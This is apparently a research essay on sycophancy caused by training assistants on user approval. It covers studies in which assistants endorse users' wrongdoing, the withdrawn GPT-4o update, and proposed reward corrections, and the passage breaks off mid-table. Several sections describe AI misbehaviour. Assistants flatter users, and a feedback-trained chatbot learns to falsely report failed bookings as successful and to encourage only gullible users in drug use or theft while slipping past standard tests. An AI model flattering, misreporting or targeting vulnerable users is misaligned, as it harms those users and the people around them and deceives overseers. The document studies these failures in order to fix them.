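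The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with those difficult sentences. Search results and quotations improved people's ratings when the AI was right and did not make them worse when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. The best combination reached 91.3% accuracy. It used the AI's ratings where the AI was confident, and ratings from people with search results and quotations elsewhere. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made their ratings worse.

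*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar difficulty on 122 items where an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

In a much larger study, people with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who worked without it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions and plans that might be unsafe. The researchers took the most common answer from each group of three people. These groups were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% when an AI model suggested up to three answers, and 64.5% when a model divided the task into parts and filled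 in most of them.

Average accuracy changed little, but accuracy on the items that the AI models got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with suggested answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with divided tasks. If a developer used such ratings to train a model that made the same mistakes as the assistant, the ratings would often reward those mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused the differences. The AI assistants also could not search the web, which may have made their advice worse.

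Reviewers of default judgments, which a court can issue when a defendant does not respond, did better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that unaided reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every legal requirement they checked. With its help, they matched or beat the AI on most requirements. They sometimes accepted bad advice but caught most of the AI's mistakes, perhaps because each requirement gave them something specific to verify.

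## Whether people's approval is a guide to what is good for them

Many customers in the simulated shop regretted a purchase once they learned the product was unsuitable. In other cases, nothing happens to change the user's mind. Suppose a man reads his partner's private messages, quarrels with her about it, and asks an assistant whether he was wrong. The assistant replies that his worry was understandable and that he had a right to know. He likes the reply, presses thumbs-up, and would do the same the next day. A good reward model could predict this. The advice may still have been bad for him, and it was probably bad for his partner.

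A user's momentary approval is what they think of an answer as they read it. Their later endorsement is what they think of it after they have reflected or seen what followed. Their welfare is how well their life goes, and the welfare of other people, such as their partner, matters too. A thumbs-up records only momentary approval, so training on it is good for people only to the extent that the answers they like at the time are also good for them and others.

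### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 assistants endorsed what users had done or meant to do. This is different from agreeing with users' factual claims. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you", it has endorsed the action while contradicting the user's statement. Cheng also led *ELEPHANT*, which found that preference datasets lean slightly towards validation.

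The researchers used 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions. Forum users describe a quarrel and others vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose only posts whose writers were voted at fault. The harmful actions included lying about when a document was sent and pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work. An AI judge decided whether each answer explicitly endorsed the action.

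On average, the assistants endorsed the user's conduct in 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the harmful statements. For requests for advice, Cheng and colleagues report that the assistants' rate was 48% above the human rate of 39%. They summarise the results as 49% more endorsement than people gave. The 48% and 49% appear to be differences in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. If so, the assistants endorsed the user in about 87% of the requests for advice.

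The percentages for advice and harmful statements leave out answers that took no clear side. The median assistant took a side on 1,432 harmful statements. If it answered all 6,560, an endorsement rate of 47% means that it endorsed a harmful action, such as forgery or deceit, in about one answer in ten, which is still a lot.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a milder case from the study. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the user they had done nothing wrong, praised their intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Readers can disagree about such cases, and Reddit voters have their own norms, but the researchers report similar results using crowd workers' judgments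 instead.

### What one flattering conversation does

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four quarrels, then read an answer that either endorsed or criticised that person's conduct. The first experiment also varied whether the answer sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with an assistant over eight rounds. The flattering assistant endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do.

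The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, on a seven-point scale, among people who received flattering answers. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| I would make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
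| Quality of the answers | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| I would ask again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

After a flattering conversation about a real quarrel, people felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the assistant. People rated the flattering answers more highly even though these answers made them less willing to repair the relationship, so a developer who trained a model on the ratings would get more such answers.

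The letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel showed a similar pattern. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. This may be partly because the flattering answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. Participants often described the flattering assistant as objective or fair, and those who thought their adviser more objective were more strongly affected. A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling them that an AI had written the answer made them trust it less, but it also had no significant effect on either measure.

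These experiments are good evidence that flattery and criticism have different effects, but weaker evidence of how much harm flattery does. They had no neutral condition (Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as a sign of approval), so part of the difference may come from criticism that made people doubt themselves rather than flattery that made them surer. In the third experiment, nobody established who had been at fault in the real quarrels. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and the critical assistant may have talked others into taking blame that wasn't theirs. Fault was clearer in the imagined quarrels, but the participants had nothing at stake in them.

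The researchers also measured intentions straight after a single session, in one country. They don't know whether anybody later apologised, or whether people who felt wronged by the critical assistant came to appreciate it. Each participant saw only one kind of answer, so "preferred" here means that one group gave higher ratings than another. This is similar to rating an answer with a thumbs button, but not to choosing between two answers side by side.

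### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already seen users approve of a model that behaved badly, in a product with about 500 million weekly users. The update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals also included more recent data and changes to memory. Before release, the results of the company's standard behaviour tests looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The users who received the update seemed to like it.

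Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said this one's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave favourable numbers more weight than a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

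The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Its second, published on 2 May, was more cautious about causes. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have together made the model sycophantic by weakening the primary reward signal. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable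 answers. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

The company did not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings or publish the weight it gave them, so the episode is only suggestive evidence that such ratings cause sycophancy. The company also did not say how many users had been harmed, as opposed to annoyed or unsettled. The episode is stronger evidence that user testing can miss a model's problems, because real users responded favourably to the finished model in A/B tests a few days before the company withdrew it.

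Users' opinions were still useful, and their feedback was also among the signals that led to the withdrawal. Complaints that the model had become a flatterer were a better guide than thumbs ratings and usage figures, which capture how people respond to an answer at the time. The complaints were judgments about many answers, made with some distance from them.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would change how it collected feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change would bring training closer to what people later endorse, but not necessarily to what is good for them,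 since a person can be satisfied for years with something that harms them.

### Harm aimed at the most susceptible users

Average satisfaction can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which had already received safety training. They trained it on single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons between responses. Other language models simulated the users and supplied the ratings. After each round of training, the updated assistant talked to more simulated users, whose ratings were used in the next round.

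In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rated it well if it supported them. Within a few rounds it was encouraging them and offering practical advice. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with extreme opinions.

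At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Most rewarded sound advice. The rest rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these susceptible users made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

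So small a minority can matter because the optimal model is calculated separately for each prompt, and a description of the user is part of the prompt. Suppose the starting model encourages a harmful plan 1% of the time. The 2% of users who are susceptible prefer encouragement to a warning by 80 to 20, and everyone else prefers the warning by the same margin. If the reward model cannot distinguish the groups, the majority's preference prevails, and training at β = 5 almost eliminates encouragement. If it can distinguish them, the exact optimum is to encourage susceptible users 91% of the time. Across all users, the rate rises only from 1% to 1.8%, which a developer watching the average could easily miss.

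The experiment does not show how many real users would reward an assistant for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable and argue only that some minority of people plausibly gives such feedback. The clues about which users were susceptible were also fairly plain, because the researchers told the model that wrote the users' descriptions to include them. Real conversations may offer weaker clues, although an assistant that remembers months of conversations may have many to draw on.

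### Which preferences ought to count

The economist John Harsanyi thought that a person's interests depend on that person's own preferences, but not on all of them. His paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* distinguishes actual preferences, which people show in their choices and statements, from informed preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. A man with pneumonia who asks for a useless drug because he believes it is the best one has an actual preference for that drug and an informed preference for an effective one.

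On this view, the approval that Cheng and colleagues measured is suspect because the flattering answers included less about the other person in the quarrel, which left people with less of the relevant information when they judged the advice. The man who read his partner's messages might have thought differently of the assistant's answer if it had described how the discovery felt to her. If he had considered that and still approved, Harsanyi would have no grounds for saying that the answer was against the man's interests.

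People can choose what is bad for them even when they are well informed. An addict may know exactly what a drug is doing and still take it. Harsanyi argues that if the addict has concluded he would be better off without the drug, and shows that he is serious, for instance by seeking medical help, then his real preference is to be without it, even if he gives in when the craving comes. Harsanyi also excludes preferences that come from compulsion or self-deception. A user who returns every night to an assistant that flatters him, and wishes he didn't, is in a similar position, and his ratings and usage reflect his craving rather than his considered judgment.

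Preferences that harm others need a different argument, since a fully informed sadist may remain a sadist. Harsanyi would exclude "external preferences", meaning preferences about how other people's lives should go, when adding up the good of society. He had earlier defended excluding sadistic wishes by arguing that our reason for satisfying other people's preferences is human sympathy, which cannot oblige us to help someone cause needless suffering, however many sadists would enjoy it. The sadist's wish for food or company still counts as much as anyone's, and only the wish to hurt people is excluded.

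Excluding all external preferences from preference training would remove too much. A rater who marks down an answer because it would help a stalker find a stranger is also expressing a preference about someone else's life, and developers want to keep that rating. They need to exclude malicious preferences, which they can't identify just by checking whom a preference concerns.

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, distinguishes two ways to protect people from cruel preferences. The usual way is a system of rights, which counts everyone's preferences and then forbids certain results. Goodin calls this an output filter. He prefers an input filter, which removes the offending preference before the rest are added up, because counting a wish to humiliate people already disrespects them, even if the wish never prevails. In AI training, a rule that blocks dangerous answers regardless of their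 reward is an output filter, while leaving certain ratings out of the reward model's data is an input filter. The input filter also has a practical advantage, because a reward model that has learned to reward cruelty will do so even in answers that no rule covers.

Goodin wants to justify filtering people's preferences by appeal to their own wider preferences wherever possible. A choice may misrepresent what someone wants because they lacked information or failed to imagine an alternative. People may agree to stop meddling in one another's lives if others do the same. They may have preferences about their preferences, like a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes. Their plans may also imply a preference they deny, as in Goodin's borrowed example of a driver who won't wear a seat belt although almost everything else he hopes to do depends on staying alive. Finally, if we count people's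 preferences because we respect people, that respect gives us a reason to ignore preferences for degrading people.

All of these arguments depend on knowing why somebody wants something, and preference data rarely include the reason. A thumbs-up on an angry letter may come from a bully or from a tenant whose landlord has ignored polite letters. Goodin's approach would require developers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices, or to ask people when they are calmer which of their reactions they want an assistant to act on.

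Goodin also observes that people often filter their own preferences when they decide something together. Arguments that carry weight in private are hard to make in public, and he cites observers of Thai village meetings who found that villagers voted with more concern for the community than they had said they would. Raters may likewise give more thought to what is good for others when asked "Which answer should an assistant give to people in this situation?" than when asked "Which answer do you like?"

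### Standards for a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that repairing preferences is not enough. They distinguish elicited preferences, which are whatever a method such as RLHF collects; welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own good; and all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social concerns. Suppose most users say they would enjoy an assistant that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may be a fair way to estimate their immediate enjoyment, but it is a poor way to find out whether the assistant should reproduce the stories. The same people might vote differently on that question.

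Informed preferences solve part of the problem, because some changes of mind come from learning. But people also take up a new way of life, drift away from an old one, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, and their later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. An assistant that satisfies a person's present preferences may also be changing their future ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about preferences over different spans of time. A person may want reassurance tonight, a calmer temper this year and a lasting marriage, and it is unclear which should take priority. A test that only checks whether people get what they say they want cannot distinguish a system that respects them from one that has taught them to want what it provides.

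Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training an assistant to meet standards for its role that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. They describe a good assistant as one that does not claim to be certain of what a person values, and that helps the person make a hard choice without pretending to know the right one. It puts the person's values ahead of their immediate requests when the two conflict, and it leaves room for those values to change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so if a user wants to hurt someone out of anger, it might try to dissuade them, and it might refuse to help. The standards can differ from one kind of AI system to another.

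This departs less from current practice than it sounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that paid annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they personally want it. Their ratings are therefore already evidence about a standard. For narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or buying groceries, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see little wrong with learning a simple reward from people's preferences. Thumbs ratings from ordinary users fit this account much less well because nobody tells them which standard to apply, and the man who read his partner's messages, for example, was rating how the answer made him feel.

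### The objection from autonomy

If a developer trains an assistant to give people something other than what they choose, at present the developer decides what that is. Critics of paternalism object that this replaces the judgment of hundreds of millions of people with that of one company. Harsanyi himself provides much of the support for this objection. He thinks it is morally unacceptable to require a competent adult to live by our values, and that we have no rational basis for defining someone's real interests by our preferences instead of theirs. An outsider can say that a young man who chose history over mathematics misjudged his own talent, but not that he chose wrongly because mathematics is the nobler subject.

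Informed preferences do not fully escape the problem, because nobody can observe them. As Harsanyi concedes, anyone estimating what a person would want with better information must rely on their own idea of what information is correct. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects to a related part of Harsanyi's theory, which sets aside decisions that people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath argues that this makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The objection applies directly to angry users, because anger sometimes distorts judgment but is sometimes the correct response to mistreatment. A developer that discounts every angry rating will produce an assistant that tells people with real grievances to calm down.

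One reply to the charge of paternalism is that an assistant can decline to flatter people without restricting their freedom. Harsanyi would prevent people from harming themselves only in extreme cases or when others are at serious risk, but he thinks he may refuse to help them do it. He says he has no right to stop an alcoholic from drinking by force, but also no duty to buy the alcoholic a drink. An assistant that says "I think you owe her an apology" leaves the user as free as before, and better informed about how others might see the matter. The charge is stronger against an assistant that refuses to write a letter the user asks for, and strongest against one that writes a milder letter without saying so.

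Another reply is that an AI company is not entitled to judge what is good for its users. Goodin, in an earlier chapter of the same book, allows public officials to overrule people's choices in some cases, such as those involving small probabilities or the distant future. He trusts the officials because they have no personal stake in the individual's decision and voters can remove them. An AI company meets neither condition, since it has a commercial interest in whether users come back and users cannot vote out its management. But this counts at least as heavily against training on approval. The company still decides whether to collect thumbs ratings, how much weight to give them and how hard to optimise for them, so it has not left the decision to users. Its commercial interest also gives it a reason to favour flattery, which Cheng and colleagues found makes people more likely to return.

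OpenAI partly accepted the objection after the GPT-4o episode. It acknowledged that one default personality could not suit everyone, promised users a choice of several, and said it was looking for ways to let the public influence the default. Choosing a personality in advance is better evidence of what a person wants than a thumbs-up given in the middle of a quarrel. It resembles a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Some people will still choose a flattering personality. If they do so knowingly and only their own welfare is at stake, the case for overruling them is weak. It is much stronger if the flattery encourages them to mistreat someone else, who had no say in the choice.

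### What long-term evidence would decide

The disagreement is partly a factual one about how people respond to an assistant that makes their lives worse. Those who trust approval expect people to stop using it, or at least rate it lower. Others expect the harm to be too slow, too hard to trace or too pleasant for people to react that way. Finding out which side is right requires observing people over more than one session.

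A better test would give several thousand volunteers an assistant for a year. Some would get one that endorses their conduct as often as commercial assistants did in the *Science* study, some a candid one, and some a choice between the two, which they could change at any time. A further group would go without, to provide the neutral comparison that the existing experiments lack. The researchers would record people's ratings at the time, then show them a sample of the same answers months later and ask again. (Delayed ratings can also serve as training data.)

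Researchers would also need measures of welfare that do not depend on what users think of the assistant. Partners and friends could report whether quarrels had ended and anyone had apologised. Researchers could also track users' debts, sleep, loneliness and time spent with other people. It would be unethical to assign anyone an assistant that encourages violence or drug use, so researchers would still have to study the most serious harms through incidents and complaints.

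If the flattering assistant won higher ratings at first but lower ones later, the problem would be relying on momentary approval, and relying on later endorsement instead would be a reasonable remedy. If people still endorsed the assistant after a year while their friendships were failing, later endorsement would be a poor guide too. Before concluding this, the researchers would have to check whether the assistant had changed the standards people judged it by, which they could do by showing the same conversations, without names, to volunteers from the other groups. If only the people who had spent a year with the flattering assistant approved of its answers, using it had probably caused their approval.

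No result would settle the whole dispute. A person might keep the flattering assistant, lose two friends, learn exactly why, and still say that it was worth it. Harsanyi would have to accept that judgment about the person's own interests, but someone would not have to if they believed that friendship is good for people whether or not they want it. Still, if most people preferred the candid assistant after using both, and their relationships also went better with it, developers could choose it without first settling what welfare is.

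## Whether the bias can be removed while people remain the judges

A developer who wants a candid assistant may still have to train it on ratings that slightly favour agreement. The developer can keep the ratings and correct the reward derived from them, or change who gives the ratings, what they know and when they give them.

### A penalty on agreeing with false claims

Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest correction that would stop preference training from making a model more sycophantic. They require that, on a prompt containing a false claim, the trained model endorses the claim no more often than the starting model did. Many models would satisfy this, including one that ignores the ratings altogether. From these they pick the model closest, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a developer can obtain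 it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses the false claim:

λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β · r) over the starting model's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers.

In the worked example, endorsing answers have a reward advantage of 0.41, so the penalty is also 0.41, and endorsement stays at 30% instead of rising to 76.5% at β = 5. If raters prefer correction, the penalty is zero and training reduces endorsement as usual. In both cases the reward still ranks correcting answers against each other, so the model can learn from raters which corrections are clear or kind.

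When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure. Suppose half of the endorsing answers have a reward of 0 and half a reward of 1, while every correcting answer has a reward of 0.5. The averages are equal, but strong optimisation favours the best endorsing answers. To offset this, the penalty on endorsing answers has to be 0.12 at β = 1 and 0.36 at β = 5.

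Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not suit new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. It keeps the average endorsement rate from rising, although the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Neither version is designed to make the model less sycophantic than it was at the start, so neither would remove agreement that came from pretraining or instruction tuning.

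The developer also needs a reliable way to detect endorsement during training. Shapira and colleagues suggest an AI judge or a small classifier, but warn that an answer can endorse a claim through selective emphasis, and that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector misses one endorsing answer in ten because the endorsement is subtle. With a penalty of 0.41 at β = 5, subtle endorsements would grow from 3% of all answers to 19%, and total endorsement would rise from 30% to 42%. The developer must also know which claims are false, including those that fooled the raters.

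Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They say the more important question is whether the penalty can reduce sycophancy without losing the other benefits of preference training, and they leave that to future work.

### A test on comments about poems

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a similar penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect sycophancy from the reward model's own internal activations, using about 400 labelled examples. Some examples showed an assistant agreeing with a user who was right, so that the probe would not treat all agreement as sycophancy. The probe correctly classified 94% of examples held back from training. The researchers subtracted its score from the reward, scaled so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward.

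They then asked a language model to comment on poems. The user said they really liked the poem, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. The model wrote up to 32 comments each time, and the reward model selected one. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the comment was more positive when the user gave an opinion than when the user gave none. They measured how far the comments followed the user by taking how often this happened when the user liked the poem and subtracting how often it happened when the user disliked it.

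Across 300 poems, the difference grew with N under the original reward and shrank under the corrected one. With a second reward model, trained only on AI-made preferences, the original reward already reduced the difference, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that this model may have lacked direct human bias, or may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy.

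The experiment shows that a penalty can reduce one kind of flattery, but the researchers did not measure whether the selected comments were any good. In the probe's training examples about poems, the non-sycophantic comments were neutral, so the penalty may have worked partly by favouring bland comments. Best-of-32 is also a mild test because it can only choose among answers the model already gives, whereas reinforcement learning could teach the model forms of flattery that the probe misses.

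### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues object more generally to such corrections. Removing one feature from the reward leaves the optimisation pressure in place, and training may then push harder on another feature, which they call reward bias substitution.

They demonstrated it by training a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to maximise a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token in the answer. They did four training runs with no penalty and four with each of two penalty sizes.

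| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Smaller penalty | Larger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

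The penalty shortened answers as intended. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called it a success. Training without the penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

Lamparth and colleagues think the cause is that hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a model trained to be brief drops its hedges. They did not test this directly. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the model became overconfident mostly because it was wrong more often. They also didn't check whether the model declined to answer more questions. Results varied widely between runs with the larger penalty, with a 95% interval for trivia accuracy of 29% to 52%, but that whole interval is below the one for runs with no penalty. The experiment used one language model,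 one reward model and one set of prompts.

Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, but a length penalty could affect it elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users whom others had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty would favour endorsement in such cases.

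### Why a fixed test set can't reveal the change

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Suppose length, confidence and quality are unrelated in this set. The developer measures how much the reward depends on length, subtracts that amount, and measures again on the same answers. The dependence is now zero, but only because the developer calculated the correction to produce that result.

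Training uses different answers, namely the ones that the starting model writes. In those answers, length may go together with other features, and by the covariance rule the old reward for length was also pushing those features up or down. The correction removes that push. In the simplified case that Lamparth and colleagues analyse, if the original reward gave length a weight of 1, the correction changes the average of any other feature g by

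−β · Cov(g, length)

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. If its longer answers tend to be more hesitant, the correction makes the trained model more confident. If its longer answers tend to be better, the correction lowers quality. Neither tendency appears in the test set.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward, correction and test set can lead to four different outcomes with four different starting models. The table adapts their example.

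| The starting model's longer answers are | Quality after correction | Confidence after correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Rises | Unchanged | Bias removed |
| Worse and less confident | Rises | Rises | Improvement, with a new bias |
| Slightly better and less confident | Falls | Rises | Bias moved |
| Better | Falls | Unchanged | Overcorrection |

Every score on the test set is the same in all four cases, even if the developer knows the true quality of each answer in it. Adding questions about sycophancy would not help, because the answers in the test set would still not be the ones that training produces. If the test set consists of the starting model's own answers, however, the developer can reweight them to estimate the result of training. The estimate is poor if training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

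The alternative is to optimise the same starting model twice, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, and compare the two resulting models' answers. If quality has risen and other irrelevant features have stayed the same, the correction worked. Short training runs or best-of-N are enough for a first check. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a starting model from another family. They also want developers to report how the correction changed the spread of rewards, because shrinking every reward has the same effect as lowering β.

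This comparison requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward. Lamparth and colleagues were able to use trivia questions with known answers, but developers rely on raters largely for requests that have no known correct answer. The comparison also can't rule out a shift to features that nobody thought to measure.

### How published remedies fare

Lamparth and colleagues retested two published corrections for length by using each of five reward models to select the best of 64 answers to a prompt. One correction, a statistical adjustment, cut the average correlation between reward and length across a whole test set from 0.32 to 0.04. But the selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the adjustment gave three of the four most recent reward models a stronger correlation than before, now in favour of short answers. Measured by a win rate that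 controls for length, the adjustment made the selected answers worse than the original reward did for two of the five reward models and better for two.

The other correction removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's activations. It improved the selected answers for four reward models and made them worse for one. Some of the same researchers designed the correction, so an outside replication would be useful. Still, the result suggests that correcting a reward can work.

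They also surveyed 30 published remedies for biased rewards and found none with the reported evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias without moving it to another feature or overcorrecting. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of the remedies, counting the two that Lamparth and colleagues retested. Studies of another twelve reported better answers but did not track enough other features. Studies of the remaining 13, including Papadatos and Freedman's, did not isolate the effect on quality. The reported results are compatible with failure, but the survey doesn't show that these remedies failed.

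### Better conditions for raters

If people gave better ratings, developers would have less bias to remove afterwards, but small improvements may not be enough. If a starting model endorses a false claim 30% of the time, and raters' preference for endorsement falls from 60–40 to 55–45, the model still endorses the claim 54% of the time after training at β = 5. If raters prefer correction 60–40, the rate falls to 5%.

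If raters choose falsehoods because they can't check them, more time and better tools could remove the bias. Jain and colleagues found that search results helped, but they did not train a model on the ratings.

Written guidelines can settle what a word such as "helpful" means. A rule such as "mark down an answer that endorses a false claim, however kind it is" would also help raters who know the claim is false but think it rude to say so, though not raters who believe the claim themselves.

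Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into the rating task. Repeating an item in a later session can expose raters who have no opinion, and rewording it can expose opinions that depend on phrasing. Randomising the order of answers can reveal raters who are taking shortcuts. Developers could then discard some ratings, give others less weight or rewrite the question. Filtering out inconsistent raters changed some verdicts in their data, but they did not test how this filtering would affect a trained model.

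Filtering out raters who guess can even strengthen a bias that the other raters hold consistently. Suppose half of all raters guess, and the other half prefer endorsement by 60 to 40. The combined split is 55 to 45. Removing the raters who guess makes it 60 to 40, and endorsement after training at β = 5 is then 76.5%, compared with 54% without filtering.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose recruiting a more representative pool of raters, then checking the data for groups of claims where raters reward agreement when they should not, and giving comparisons involving those claims less weight. The check requires someone to decide which claims are valid. Their AI judge, which makes such decisions, matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 answers. They tested neither proposal by training a model.

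### Ratings given after the consequences

With hindsight feedback, people rate a conversation after they know the outcome, so they don't have to predict it. Liang and colleagues reason that a customer who rates the conversation straight away has to predict whether the product will suit them, so an assistant can raise its rating by making the customer too hopeful.

Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes, because waiting for real ones would be slow and exposing people to bad ones could be unethical. A language model plays the customer, makes a choice, learns from the simulation whether the product meets the customer's needs, and only then rates the assistant. Errors in the simulation don't give the assistant a reason to mislead, as long as nothing the assistant says can influence the simulated outcome.

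The method helped customers in the shop experiment, and it also increased the real benefit to simulated users who wanted restaurant recommendations or advice on courses. Its effect on sycophancy outside the shop was small. On a general benchmark where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.685 before training, 0.667 after training on later ratings and 0.700 after training on early ones.

The simulated customer supplied the training ratings, so the experiment doesn't directly show what an assistant would learn from people's later ratings. The people who tried the finished assistants did tell them apart once they knew the outcome, which is some reason for optimism. But those who bought nothing learned nothing more, so their later ratings could not show whether the assistant had put them off a good product.

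Hindsight also helps only when a mistake has consequences that the rater eventually sees. Someone who buys the wrong television finds out, but someone who believes that astronauts can see the Great Wall from the Moon may never learn that they can't. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the outcome may take months to emerge and depend on much besides the advice, and a simulation would have to predict how the other person would react.

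### When the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference training produces more sycophantic models when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. A rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, and a rater who wrote the prompt will share any false belief they sincerely stated in it.

Suppose 20% of people hold a misconception and prefer answers that endorse it by 80 to 20, while everyone else prefers a correction by the same margin. If randomly chosen strangers rate the answers, the endorsing answer wins 32% of comparisons. If the people who stated the misconception rate them, it wins 80%. The reward model would learn to favour the correction in the first case and the endorsement in the second, although people's opinions are the same in both.

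Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets that differ in who rated the answers and in what role, which seems to make a comparison possible.

| Dataset | Who rated | Who wrote the prompts | The rater's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | Probably the same workers, acting as users | Choose the more helpful answer |
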